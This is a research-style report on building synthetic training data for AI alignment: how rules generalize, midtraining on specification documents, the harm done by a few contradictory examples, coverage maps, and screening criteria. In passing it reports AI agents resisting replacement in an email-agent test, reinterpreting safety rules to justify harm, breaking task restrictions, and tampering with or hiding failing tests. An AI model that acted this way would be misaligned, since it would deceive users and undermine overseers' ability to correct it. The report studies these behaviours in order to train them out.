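When the training data demonstrated only half of the rules, the model became less likely to use the other half. Perhaps a thousand programs that never use a feature act as evidence that programmers don't use it. When the researchers trained a similar model using RL with reasoning, it used the undemonstrated rules more often, so the decline isn't inevitable. But use of those rules levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

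Two other studies also found partial transfer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections that cited the articles of a constitution into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. For each of five articles, they then removed from later training every chat example that cited it. The model still cited the missing articles, but at only 21% of the usual rate on average, and citing an article is easier than obeying it. A model trained without the reflections never cited the missing articles.

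*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested models on tasks with restrictions that could be advantageous to break. On the kind of task it had trained on, a safety-trained model broke the restrictions in none of 48 attempts, while a model trained only for the task broke them every time. Most of this protection did not carry over to a kind of task outside the training, where the safety-trained model broke the restrictions in 27 attempts, compared with 36 for the task-trained model and 29 for the base model.

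These results look poor next to OpenAI's, but the shipping and Python rules they test are arbitrary. Someone who understood five clauses of the charter perfectly could not work out that the limit is three trips a week, whereas someone who understood why honesty matters in medicine could work out most of what it requires in law. Developers can therefore roughly test a gap in a dataset by asking whether a sensible person who had learned the rest could fill it. Such a person could infer much of a constitution, but often not its specific commitments, such as exactly when an agent must stop and ask for approval, so those need their own examples.

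### Documents that explain the rules

Developers might hope to close such gaps by explaining the rules instead of demonstrating them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this. In its experiments, models were trained on documents about a specification before being fine-tuned on examples of the behaviour it describes. In a toy version, one copy of a model was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same chats, which expressed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that fitted either value. The documents determined which value each copy learned. The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions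 on politics.

Li and colleagues next tried a specification about self-preservation. The training examples were single-turn conversations, while the test put the model in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may soon be replaced. Training on both documents and examples reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Examples alone, even with written-out reasoning, left it at 48% and 14% respectively. Models trained on 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for about the same result, although with enough examples Qwen3 nearly caught up without any documents.

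They also compared breadth with explanation. Starting from five rules, they wrote one specification that explained the reasons for each rule and another, equally long, that split each rule into many subrules. Both reduced misbehaviour on the agent tests, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this reinterpretation occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Extra categories and better explanations can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a protocol that asks only for more categories may be relying on the less effective of the two.

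OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, roughly 340 million tokens, about AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In chat tests, the first two copies scored at least as well as the third, and the second usually did as well as the first. Averaged over the agent tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

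Part of the conflict probably arises because Li and colleagues followed the documents with examples of the intended behaviour, whereas OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The content also differed, since one set of documents explained a specification and the other told stories about AIs making choices. But combining documents with examples isn't dependable either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with two values each, and found that the combination had a clear effect beyond what each produced alone in six of the twelve cases. A protocol could reasonably require documents that explain each rule, but it shouldn't count a document as a demonstration.

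### Contradictory examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested what happens when a few fine-tuning examples are wrong. The model could choose crews by following the charter or by picking the cheapest. In the basic version, both rules gave the same answer in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, so the examples alone could not show the model which rule to follow. The researchers then tested it on cases where the rules disagreed. In other versions, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with clear ones in which the two rules gave different answers.

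The table gives the share of test cases in which each model followed the charter. The documents are about the charter and total 50 million tokens for the smallest model and 190 million for each of the others.

| Model | Ambiguous examples only | With documents | With 164 charter examples | With both | With documents and 164 profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 65% | 88% | 9% |
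| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 85% | 91% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 77% | 92% | 13% |

In the last column, 164 examples erased nearly everything the models had learned from the documents. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised GLM-4.5-Air's figure only from 13% to 17%. Each entry comes from a single training run, but the pattern is the same in all three models.

Part of the explanation is that the 2% figure is misleading. An example teaches a model which rule to follow only if the rival rule would have given a different answer. The other 98% of the examples fitted both rules, so every example that distinguished them pointed to profit. The same logic applies to the fourth column, where 164 examples that pointed to the charter did as much for Gemma 3 12B as 50 million tokens of documents.

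This can't be the full explanation, because a small share of bad examples increased misbehaviour even when the rest were good. The researchers rebuilt the self-preservation experiment of Li and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses that contradicted the specification. With documents, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the examples were contradictory, and to 67% when 20% were. Without documents, it started at 44% and rose to 65% when 2% were contradictory. The documents therefore helped at every level, but the model remained sensitive to contradictory examples. Qwen3 was less sensitive, so 2% is not a universal threshold.

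A developer might not notice this. In the shipping experiment, the GLM model trained with 164 profit examples showed about as much knowledge of the charter as the one trained without them, recited it as readily, and expressed a preference for following rules over making money about as often. Only the assignments revealed the difference. Questions about a model's values are therefore a poor check on whether its training data were consistent.

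For the invented honesty dataset of 12,000 conversations, 2% is 240 conversations, enough to fill 16 of the 800 cells. A developer could meet every quota and correctly report that 98% of the items follow the specification, while every Swahili conversation in which an agent is threatened with replacement teaches the model to lie. Such errors seem likely to cluster, because a generator that misreads an unclear passage of a constitution will probably misread it the same way each time. A protocol that only counts missing items would record those cells as complete, so it also needs to limit contradictory items within each cell, not just on average across the dataset.

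Contradictions can also come from outside the dataset. *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes an extreme case in which a system learns to seek power ruthlessly and then, in a final step, to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who never would. A strong reasoner might decide that the final step was a mistake. A more ordinary example is a coding environment that rewards an agent whenever the tests pass, even if the agent tampered with them. However careful the honesty data are, the agent would still learn from this environment that tampering is rewarded. The protocol should therefore name the other training data that bear on the same decisions, even if a different team owns them.

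### Which dimensions deserve quotas

The honesty protocol treats setting, source of pressure, subject area and language alike, which the evidence doesn't support. The case for a full set of quotas is weakest for subject area, because training on health alone improved behaviour on so many other tests. It is stronger for source of pressure, which changes the decision the model faces. Practice in resisting a user who wants flattery may not teach a model to admit a mistake that could lead to its own replacement. The case for setting falls somewhere in between. Training on advice in plain chats greatly improved the conduct of agents, but Claude 4 shows the risk of taking almost all the data from one setting, and adding unused tools takes very little work.

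None of these experiments left out a language, so the case for equal numbers in English and Swahili rests on fairness to users or on caution. Both are decent reasons that the protocol can state.

Setting equal quotas also assumes that an extra example helps about as much in one cell as in another. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in chat training from 0% to 60%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, improved sharply at first and only modestly beyond 5%. Scores on following the constitution and on moral dilemmas barely changed at any level. The models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but this pattern suggests giving every important cell a modest minimum before adding large numbers of examples to a few.

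For the honesty dataset, a developer could drop subject area from the grid and still require a mixture of subjects overall. That leaves 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 cells. Fifty conversations in each would use 4,000 of the 12,000, and the other 8,000 could go to cases in which honesty and a rival rule give different answers. If a user asks whether a program works, and it does, an honest model and a flattering one will both say yes, so the conversation counts toward a quota but teaches almost nothing about honesty. If the program fails and the user clearly wants good news, the two models will answer differently. A quota could count only conversations in which the answers differ, with the rival rule recorded next to each. This would be harder to satisfy with easy items than a plain count, though a developer could still write rival rules that no model would ever follow.

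Nobody has compared such a grid against equal quotas on the same budget. Until someone does, a developer can check the assumption about subjects by leaving one of them, say personal finance, out of training and testing the model on it. If the model is as honest about personal finance as about subjects it was trained on, such as medicine, the subject quotas were unnecessary; otherwise, the developer can write the missing conversations.

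## Dividing a subject into parts and measuring coverage

A developer has to name personal finance as a subject before they can deliberately leave it out of a dataset or notice that a generator skipped it. Generated scenarios have no fixed population to count, so a coverage protocol uses a map, which is a written list of cells that the developer agrees to treat as the whole subject. Anyone can then calculate what share of the cells a dataset fills, and a critic who thinks the map is wrong can name the missing cell.

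A person can write four short lists and combine them into 800 cells in an afternoon. For bigger or less familiar subjects, some researchers now have a language model divide up the subject. This is faster, but it leaves out any part the model doesn't produce.

### How Simula builds and uses a map

Researchers at Google and EPFL, a Swiss university, built Simula. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, explain it with a dataset of stories about cats:

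1. **Factors.** A model reads a description of the dataset and proposes the main ways in which items can differ, such as the type of cat, the format of the story and its intended audience. A person or a model accepts or rejects each factor.
2. **Taxonomies.** The model expands each factor into a tree, one level at a time. Domestic cats might lead to shorthairs, and shorthairs to the British shorthair. The model answers the same prompt several times at each branch, which gives unusual ideas more chances to appear.
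3. **Criticism.** In a separate call, the model adds, removes, merges and edits branches. It can also write a plan for the next level, so that one branch doesn't stop at "wild cats" while its neighbour lists breeds.
4. **Combinations.** The model decides which trees go together and in what proportions, which prevents requests such as a horror novel for toddlers. The system then draws a node from each tree, for example house cat, poem and travel enthusiast.
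5. **Prompts.** The model turns each combination into a prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a house cat that goes on an adventure. If it needs several prompts for one combination, it writes them together and keeps some of them, because prompts written separately tend to converge.
6. **Assignment.** After a generator has written the items and a critic has checked them, a model reads each item next to the full taxonomy and links it to the node that fits best.

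The last step, assignment, matters because an item can differ from its prompt. If a developer asks for a coding agent working in Swahili and gets an ordinary chat in English, the conversation should count toward the cell for ordinary English chats, not the one the developer requested. Assignment also works on datasets that people wrote or that have no labels.

Davidson and colleagues summarise the result with level ratio coverage, the share of nodes at one level of a tree that the dataset reaches. Suppose a tree has 4 types of cat and 40 breeds, and 1,000 stories reach all 4 types but only 22 breeds. Coverage is 100% at the type level and 55% at the breed level. One story is enough to cover a node, so the measure detects nodes with no stories but not nodes with very few.

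Better coverage did not always produce better models. Davidson and colleagues trained a small model on data from different versions of Simula. The full system takes up to five times as many model calls per item as the simplest version. Using the deeper levels of the trees without the varied prompts of step 5 did not improve results on law exam questions and made scaling slightly worse on school mathematics. Using both together improved results on every dataset.

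### How closely the trees match experts' trees

Davidson and colleagues tested the maps themselves by comparing Simula's trees with six made by experts. Completeness is the share of the experts' sound categories with an equivalent in the model's tree. The comparison column covers trees the same model produced without repeated proposals or criticism.

| Expert taxonomy | Simula | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
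| Chemical elements | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Minerals | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Classes of animals | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| **Average, scientific** | **0.74** | **0.52** |
| Risks of language models | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Harmful online content | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| **Average, conceptual** | **0.78** | **0.50** |

Simula did better on all six, but it still missed about a quarter of what the experts listed on average, and more than half of the animal classes. Errors near the top of a tree do the most harm, because if the model omits big wild cats, it will never propose lions or tigers.

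The scores would probably be lower for a new subject. The periodic table appears in many documents, so a model that lists nearly all the elements may only be reproducing a memorized list. Experts had also published the taxonomy of language-model risks by 2022, well before this test. A model from the same family as the generator also determined which categories matched, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that someone should repeat the test with separate models.

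They also report a figure they call coverage, which is the number of categories the model shares with the experts plus the number of new ones it adds, divided by the number of expert categories. It averages 1.72 for the conceptual trees. A figure above 1 does not mean that a map is complete, since the tree of logical fallacies scored 2.41 while missing 27% of the experts' fallacies.

### Overlapping categories and impossible combinations

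Simula builds several trees and combines them. *TreeSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a single tree and derives its branches from examples. A model writes ten varied examples, and a second call picks the one dimension that best separates them. For school mathematics, this might be the type of number, with the ten examples covering integers and fractions. Another call adds values that the examples lack, such as decimals and percentages. The system repeats this inside each part, usually four levels deep, and then writes ten items for every final part.

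The parts may overlap or leave some of the space uncovered, although Wang and colleagues say they do neither. A question that contains both a fraction and a percentage could belong to two parts, and the parts fill the space only if the model has named every value. The model can also miss whole dimensions, because it the dimensions come from differences among ten examples. If all ten honesty conversations are in English, nothing prompts the model to divide them by language. The step that adds missing values can't fix this, because it works only within a dimension the model has already chosen.

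TreeSynth produces data that are more varied and train better models. A small Llama model scored 66.7% on school mathematics after training on these data, compared with 54.9% after training on data from ordinary sampling. These results are a good reason to use the method, but Wang and colleagues measured variety by cosine similarity and did not check their list of parts against an outside list.

In *CircuitSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) criticise TreeSynth for forcing overlapping concepts into a strict tree. Their system starts from a schema, which lists the attributes an item can have, and from rules about which attributes can go together. A rule might forbid a diagnosis of pregnancy for a male patient. A large model writes 100,000 plans, and the system fits a probabilistic circuit to those that obey the rules. The circuit is a statistical model simple enough to give the exact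 probability of any combination of attributes, and it gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero. The developer can then set minimum shares for rare attributes, and the system finds the distribution that meets them and is closest to the one it learned. A smaller language model turns each plan into text.

Exact probabilities would be useful in a protocol because a developer could calculate, before generating anything, how often the system will choose a Swahili-speaking agent under threat of replacement, and raise that probability if it is too low. Minimum shares are close to quotas, but they hold only on average, so a small batch can still fall short.

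On WebNLG, a benchmark for turning database facts into sentences, CircuitSynth scored 52.1% for coverage of rare combinations, TreeSynth 35.2% and a plain Llama model 15.2%. CircuitSynth's circuit can become too large to build if nearly every attribute constrains every other. The main limitation for this purpose is that somebody has to supply the schema. CircuitSynth is good at generating data in chosen proportions across the schema's attributes, but it cannot find an attribute that the schema left out.

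### Why embedding distance does not name a gap

The usual measure of variety is the average cosine distance between items' embeddings, a single number for the whole dataset. Adding stories about lions to a set of stories about house cats raises the average, but turning half the house-cat stories into poems can raise it just as much. A developer therefore can't tell from an average of 0.6 what to write next.

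Embedding distance and taxonomy coverage can also rank datasets differently. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, human-made datasets were sometimes more varied than Simula's by embedding distance and sometimes less, but they almost always covered fewer taxonomy nodes.

Clustering the embeddings only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide what the clusters are. Jiang and colleagues described models' metaphors about time as falling into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the same example with several clustering methods and with labels from a language model, and found no support for that description.

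Distances are more useful when they are measured from a list of named topics. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) wanted training text in Indian languages that also covered obscure Indian topics. They followed Wikipedia's categories three levels down from "India" and collected more than 10,000 topic titles. They then measured how far each title was from the text they already had and generated new text about the distant ones. Because the titles came from Wikipedia, topics that its editors neglect would still be missing.

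### Three measures of coverage

Suppose the developer of the honesty dataset lets a generator write 12,000 conversations without quotas, then sorts them into the original map of 800 cells. Of these cells, 620 contain at least one conversation, but only 430 reach the quota of 15.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Cells with at least one item ÷ all cells | 620 ÷ 800 = 77.5% |
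| Quota-based | Cells that meet their quota ÷ all cells | 430 ÷ 800 = 53.75% |
| Importance-weighted | Weight of cells that meet their quota ÷ weight of all cells | 530 ÷ 1,200 = 44.2% |

The developer has decided that threats to the model's own position matter three times as much as other sources of pressure, so each cell involving such a threat has a weight of 3 in the weighted figure, and every other cell has a weight of 1. These threats account for 200 of the 800 cells, so the total weight is 600 × 1 + 200 × 3 = 1,200. If only 50 of the 430 full cells involve such a threat, the full cells weigh 380 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 530, and weighted coverage is 530 / 1,200, or about 44%. In that case, free generation has done worst where the developer most wanted examples, which the unweighted figures don't show.

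All three measures are versions of one formula:

C = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of cell i, and cᵢ is 1 if the cell meets its quota and 0 if it doesn't. Equal weights give the quota-based measure, and equal weights with every quota set to 1 give the simple measure. A protocol should state the weights and quotas as well as the cells, because otherwise a developer can report either 77.5% or 44.2% for the same conversations.

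The choice of map can matter even more. If the developer lists 15 languages instead of five, the map has 4 × 4 × 10 × 15 = 2,400 cells, and the same conversations cover 620 of them, or 25.8%. The quota-based figure falls to 17.9%. Conversely, a developer could raise the score by deleting languages.

The names of the 180 empty cells are probably more useful to the developer than any of these percentages, because they identify what to generate next. The 190 cells with 1 to 14 conversations belong on the same list.

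### Estimating missing categories from two lists

These calculations assume that the map is complete, which capture-recapture can roughly check. Ecologists developed the method to estimate the size of animal populations, and epidemiologists now use it to count patients across several databases, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. An ecologist might mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch carry a mark.

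For a map, two teams each list the situations in which a model might be dishonest, without seeing the other's work. Suppose one list has 120 entries, the other has 100, and 80 appear on both. The first team found 80% of what the second team found, so it has probably found about 80% of everything. If 120 situations are 80% of the total, the total is 150:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 120 × 100 ÷ 80 = 150

In the formula, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries. Together the teams have found 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 different situations, so about 10 are still missing. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, giving 149.9 here. The study calculates a source's coverage by dividing the number of cases that source found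 by the estimated total. Coverage here would be 80% for the first list and 93% for the two combined.

The method depends on conditions that categories don't meet well. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* names four of them: the sources are independent, researchers can match entries correctly, every case has the same chance of appearing, and the population stays fixed. The ways a model can be dishonest are not a fixed population, because new products keep creating more of them. They also don't all have the same chance of appearing, because obvious situations, such as flattering a user's poem, are more likely than obscure ones to be on both lists.

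Matching also requires judgement. One team may write "hides a failed test" and the other "overstates its progress", and somebody must decide whether these are the same situation. A strict judge who accepts only 60 matches raises the estimate to 200 situations, of which 40 are missing. A lenient judge who accepts 90 lowers it to 133, of which only about three are missing.

Systematic reviewers have had a similar problem. Rücker and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate how many articles two reviews had missed. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports that, for the first review, one statistical model gave an estimate of 82 missed articles and another gave 127.

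Independence is the condition that language models are most likely to break. Suppose there are 250 situations, and people often write about 150 of them but rarely mention the other 100. Two models trained on similar text each draw at random from the familiar 150 and never produce the rest. Lists of 120 and 100 would then share 120 × 100 ÷ 150 = 80 entries on average, and the formula would again give 150, which is correct for the familiar situations only. Since the two lists together cover 140 situations, the developer would conclude that 10 are missing when 110 are.

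There is good evidence that different companies' models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns wrong answers rather than missing categories. Still, models that share so many errors probably leave out many of the same categories too.

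*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) samples from language models and estimates how much remains unseen from the number of results that appeared once and the number that appeared twice. It presents this as an estimate of what the same sampling process could still produce, excluding anything the process could never reach. An estimate from two models' lists has the same limit, so a developer should treat it as a minimum. A third list makes it possible to test for dependence, which the French study could not do with two. It will help most if it comes from a different kind of source, such as reports of real incidents.

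### Can a model find its own omissions?

The dependence between models raises a broader objection that the whole procedure is circular. A model draws the map, writes items for every cell, assigns the items back to the cells, and reports nearly full coverage. Anything the model left off the map is also missing from the dataset, but the omission doesn't lower the score.

Davidson and colleagues' comparison with human-made data shows how this can happen. Assuming that the taxonomies are comprehensive, they conclude that the human datasets miss large parts of their subjects. But Simula generated its items from taxonomies of this kind, which gave it a large advantage on this measure. A fairer comparison would also count the human-written items that fit no node in the taxonomy. Simula's assignment step can't identify these items because it links each item to the most relevant node, even if no node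 fits well. A simple improvement would be to let the model answer "none of these" and have a person read those items.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes an expert ranking of the ten main vulnerabilities in language-model applications. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compared the ranking with a large collection of incidents and found that 2,394 of them, more than a third, fit none of the ten categories. Many were real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. OWASP never meant the list to cover such systems, so these incidents show the limits of its coverage rather than errors in it. Forcing every incident into one of the ten categories would have hidden those limits.

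A model can find some of what it left out. In Simula's tests, the same model's completeness on the conceptual trees rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when it made repeated proposals and criticised them. More prompting may recover some of the remaining fifth, but the developer can't tell how much without a list from another source.

Human experts also miss categories. For every 100 expert categories in the conceptual trees, Simula added an average of 94 that the judging model considered sound and new. The fallacies account for most of these, and lenient judging may account for some. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat an expert's tree as the true population and a model's tree as a poor copy of it.

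### Sources from outside the model

Expert taxonomies are the easiest outside source to obtain, because many already exist. Unlike records of past events, they can include dangers that have not happened yet. But they follow what experts already study. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that most test predefined types of risk with predetermined triggers. It recommends that each benchmark state which risks it leaves out, and a coverage protocol could easily do the same. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, shares the concern that categories drawn from theory or regulation can miss failures in deployed systems, and combines expert guidance with incident records.

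Logs of real use are the best evidence of how often people do something, such as making very short searches on Autotrader, so they are well suited to setting weights. But logs only describe an existing product and its users, and a new kind of agent has no logs. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that AI also affects people who never use it, and that some complaints, such as fear of unauthorised data use, do not appear in a product's records.

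Incident records show what has gone wrong. *RealHarm* (2025) derived ten categories of hazard from failures of deployed language-model applications. It attributes most of those failures to the models' own limitations and fewer to attacks and faulty implementation, which suggests that a map consisting mostly of jailbreaks leaves out common failures. However, databases include only incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. The OECD's monitor draws its more than 17,000 incidents from news reports, so it probably over-represents spectacular failures and under-represents small, frequent ones, such as an agent slightly exaggerating its progress every day.

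Rowe and colleagues looked for less newsworthy harms on Reddit. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and found about 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model then built a taxonomy from those posts without being shown an existing one. Its 12 categories and 47 subcategories covered the risks that experts had already defined and added others, including grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

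This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can produce a better map when it works from people's own accounts. However, of 50 posts that the model had flagged as harm, two researchers judged that 15 were not. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so a map based on their posts would be a poor guide to what Swahili speakers need from an honest model.

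People from an affected group can identify harms that outsiders would not recognise. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) held five workshops where more than 100 people with disabilities described how AI models had failed them. Contributors with disabilities could then veto any proposed category they did not find meaningful. The final taxonomy includes pity, advice to hide a disability, and answers so long and disorganised that they strain a reader with dyslexia. In one example, a model tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. The request is harmless and the answer contains no offensive language, so a benchmark built around toxic text would miss it.

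This approach takes a lot of expert time, which limits breadth. Kim and colleagues wrote most of their 175 prompts by hand. Each prompt belongs to one of 12 harm categories, one of five areas of disability and one of seven areas of life, and its framing is either benign or adversarial. There are 840 possible combinations (12 × 5 × 7 × 2), so 175 prompts can cover at most 21% of them. Some combinations make no sense, so the share of meaningful combinations covered may be higher. Coverage by harm category alone is 100%, because every category has at least ten prompts.

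Members of affected groups also disagree with each other. Two annotators judged each response and disagreed on 27% of the responses, with especially low agreement on pity. Each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience. The four annotators had experience with mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but apparently not deafness, even though hearing and speech is one of the five areas. A protocol that relies on an affected group should therefore state who took part.

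Because each source has different gaps, a developer could build the map from some of them and hold out another as a test. For the honesty dataset, the developer might use a model, an expert taxonomy and a few workshops, and hold out 60 reports of dishonest behaviour by deployed systems. Suppose 12 of the 60 reports fit no cell on the map. If most of those 12 involve an agent that misled its user under pressure from another agent, the developer has found a fifth source of pressure that the map lacks. Adding it increases the map from 800 cells to 1,000. If none of the existing conversations fits the 200 new cells, simple coverage falls from 77.5% to 62%.

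## Inclusion criteria and screening

A developer with a coverage map knows which conversations to generate but still has to decide which are good enough to count toward a quota. In systematic reviews, two people make the equivalent decision using written inclusion criteria, whereas developers usually leave it to a critic model. If the critic rejects far more conversations in some cells of the map than in others, the resulting data may not have the planned coverage.

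### Rules that two screeners apply alike

Suppose the honesty protocol says only that every conversation must be "high quality". One screener rejects a conversation because its French is stiff, and another keeps it because the agent tells the truth. Neither has broken the rule. A usable rule names something that both screeners can find in the text. For the coding agent whose user wants it to hide the tax calculator's two failed tests, the protocol could set four conditions:

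| Condition | What the screener looks for | Code if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has access to a relevant fact | A log, file or message that contains the fact | F1: no fact |
| Something gives the assistant a reason to misstate it | A request, instruction or threat in the text | F2: no pressure |
| The reply states the fact | A sentence that the screener can quote | F3: fact missing or false |
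| The conversation matches its cell | Setting, source of pressure, subject and language | F4: move to another cell |

Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, measured how well nine language models agreed on 203 criteria from 24 reviews. Their statistic, Gwet's AC1, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rules excluding papers not written in English scored from 0.91 to 1, while a rule excluding papers that mention a topic only in the introduction scored 0.26. But a rule requiring a certain kind of code flaw to play "an important part" in the study scored 0.88, even though the phrase is vague. Because a rule's wording doesn't reliably predict agreement, a developer needs to try each rule on a pilot sample.

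Huotala and colleagues then rewrote the criteria of seven difficult reviews. They expanded abbreviations, split compound rules, turned negative rules into positive ones and looked up the definitions of vague terms. They also deleted rules that nobody could check from a title and abstract, such as the year of publication, and otherwise kept the original wording. Results improved modestly, with average agreement among eight newer models rising from 0.847 to 0.866 and the share of relevant papers that the models missed falling from 88% to 83%.

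One of the original rules excluded articles that only described prototypes, were not peer reviewed, were not in English or duplicated other studies. Agreement on it was 0.475. When the language requirement became a separate rule, agreement on that part was perfect, but agreement on the part about prototypes was only 0.416. Huotala and colleagues call this clear evidence for splitting rules. It seems better evidence that splitting shows where a disagreement is. That is still useful because the developer then knows which part to rewrite. Rewriting can also lower agreement, which dropped from 0.741 to 0.130 for one reworded rule.

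Protocols for generated data should also drop rules that screeners can't check. *Constitutional adapters* required a score of at least 8 out of 10 for realism, but a screener can't tell from a conversation alone how often real users behave that way. The protocol could instead require that tool outputs match the commands before them and that nobody in the conversation mentions a test. Minimum scores are also hard to interpret. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that several models' confidence scores were poorly calibrated on 821 abstracts, so a 9 from a critic may mean little until someone has checked the conversations it scored 9.

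Each extra condition is another chance to reject a sound item by mistake. If a screener judges each of six conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a sound conversation passes all six only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. When Huotala and colleagues calculated decisions from separate judgments instead of asking models for an overall verdict, average recall (the share of relevant papers that a screener keeps) fell from 0.41 to 0.38. They advise reviewers against calculating decisions this way. A developer who can generate replacements for rejected items may still prefer separate judgments, because they show why each item failed.

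### Borderline examples, reason codes and disputes

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, tested 22 downloadable models on a review of their own and scored them with F2, which combines recall with precision (the share of kept papers that belong) and gives recall more weight. When the models screened abstracts, telling them to check the inclusion criteria raised F2 by 17% over a generic prompt, and asking them to consider reasons for exclusion as well raised the gain to 28.8%. Adding examples of past decisions did not help on average. When the models screened full papers, examples worked 15% better if each included a quotation from the paper and a researcher's one-sentence reason.

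The honesty protocol could follow the same pattern for the tax calculator:

- The agent writes that "nearly all tests pass". Reject under F3, because the user can't tell that two tests fail.
- The agent reports both failures and adds that the test data may be out of date. Keep, because the agent states the fact and presents its guess as a guess.
- The agent tells the user about both failures but, at the user's request, leaves them out of a summary for a client. Reject under F3, because the client will read the summary and not the chat.

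The third decision is debatable. Writing it down prevents one screener from keeping such conversations in English while another rejects them in Hindi.

Recording a reason code for each exclusion shows which rule removes the most papers. In *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) read 132 papers in full and excluded 73 of them: 2 for the type of article, 7 for not using a language model, 18 for not generating biomedical data and 46 for lacking peer review. The review kept 59 papers, so a reader who thinks the peer-review rule is too strict can see how much it reduced the sample.

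Items that the critic fails to judge should also have their own code. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, criticise a study that dropped unjudged papers from its results, and recommend sending such papers to a person. For example, a critic might refuse to assess conversations about threats or crime, and a developer who discards these without reporting it will lose the most sensitive cells first.

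Finally, the protocol should specify in advance what happens when two screeners disagree. Huotala and colleagues point out that two models can't produce a majority, so a developer can use them only to flag disputes or to keep whatever either one keeps. Keeping disputed papers makes sense in a review, because reviewers usually catch irrelevant ones when they read the full text. Training data has no such later stage, and in the shipping experiments a few contradictory examples did a lot of damage. A safer default for training data is to reject an item if either screener rejects it, then generate a replacement for the same cell. A person should still read some of the disputed items from every cell, because this default removes the most items from cells whose cases are hardest to judge.

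### Simula's double critic

Simula first has a model compare each item with its prompt, for example to check whether a poem about a house cat is a haiku, and give an explanation and a verdict. If the verdict is negative, Simula can revise the item and check it again. For items with a right answer, Davidson and colleagues add a double critic, which asks the model in one call whether the answer is correct and in another whether it is incorrect. This can detect a model that tends to agree with any suggestion, because it would answer yes to both.

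Two formulas describe the effect. Let μ be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, p the probability that the critic accepts a correct answer, and q the probability that it accepts a wrong one:

Share accepted: A = μp + (1 − μ)q

Expected accuracy of accepted items = μp ÷ A

Suppose p is 0.95 and q is 0.30 in two cells, and the generator is right 80% of the time in the easy cell and 50% in the hard one.

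| | Easy cell | Hard cell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before screening | 80% | 50% |
| Accepted | 82% | 62.5% |
| Correct after screening | 92.7% | 76% |

The critic applies the same standard to both cells and improves accuracy in each, but it rejects 18% of the easy items and 37.5% of the hard ones. The hard cell ends up smaller and still contains more errors.

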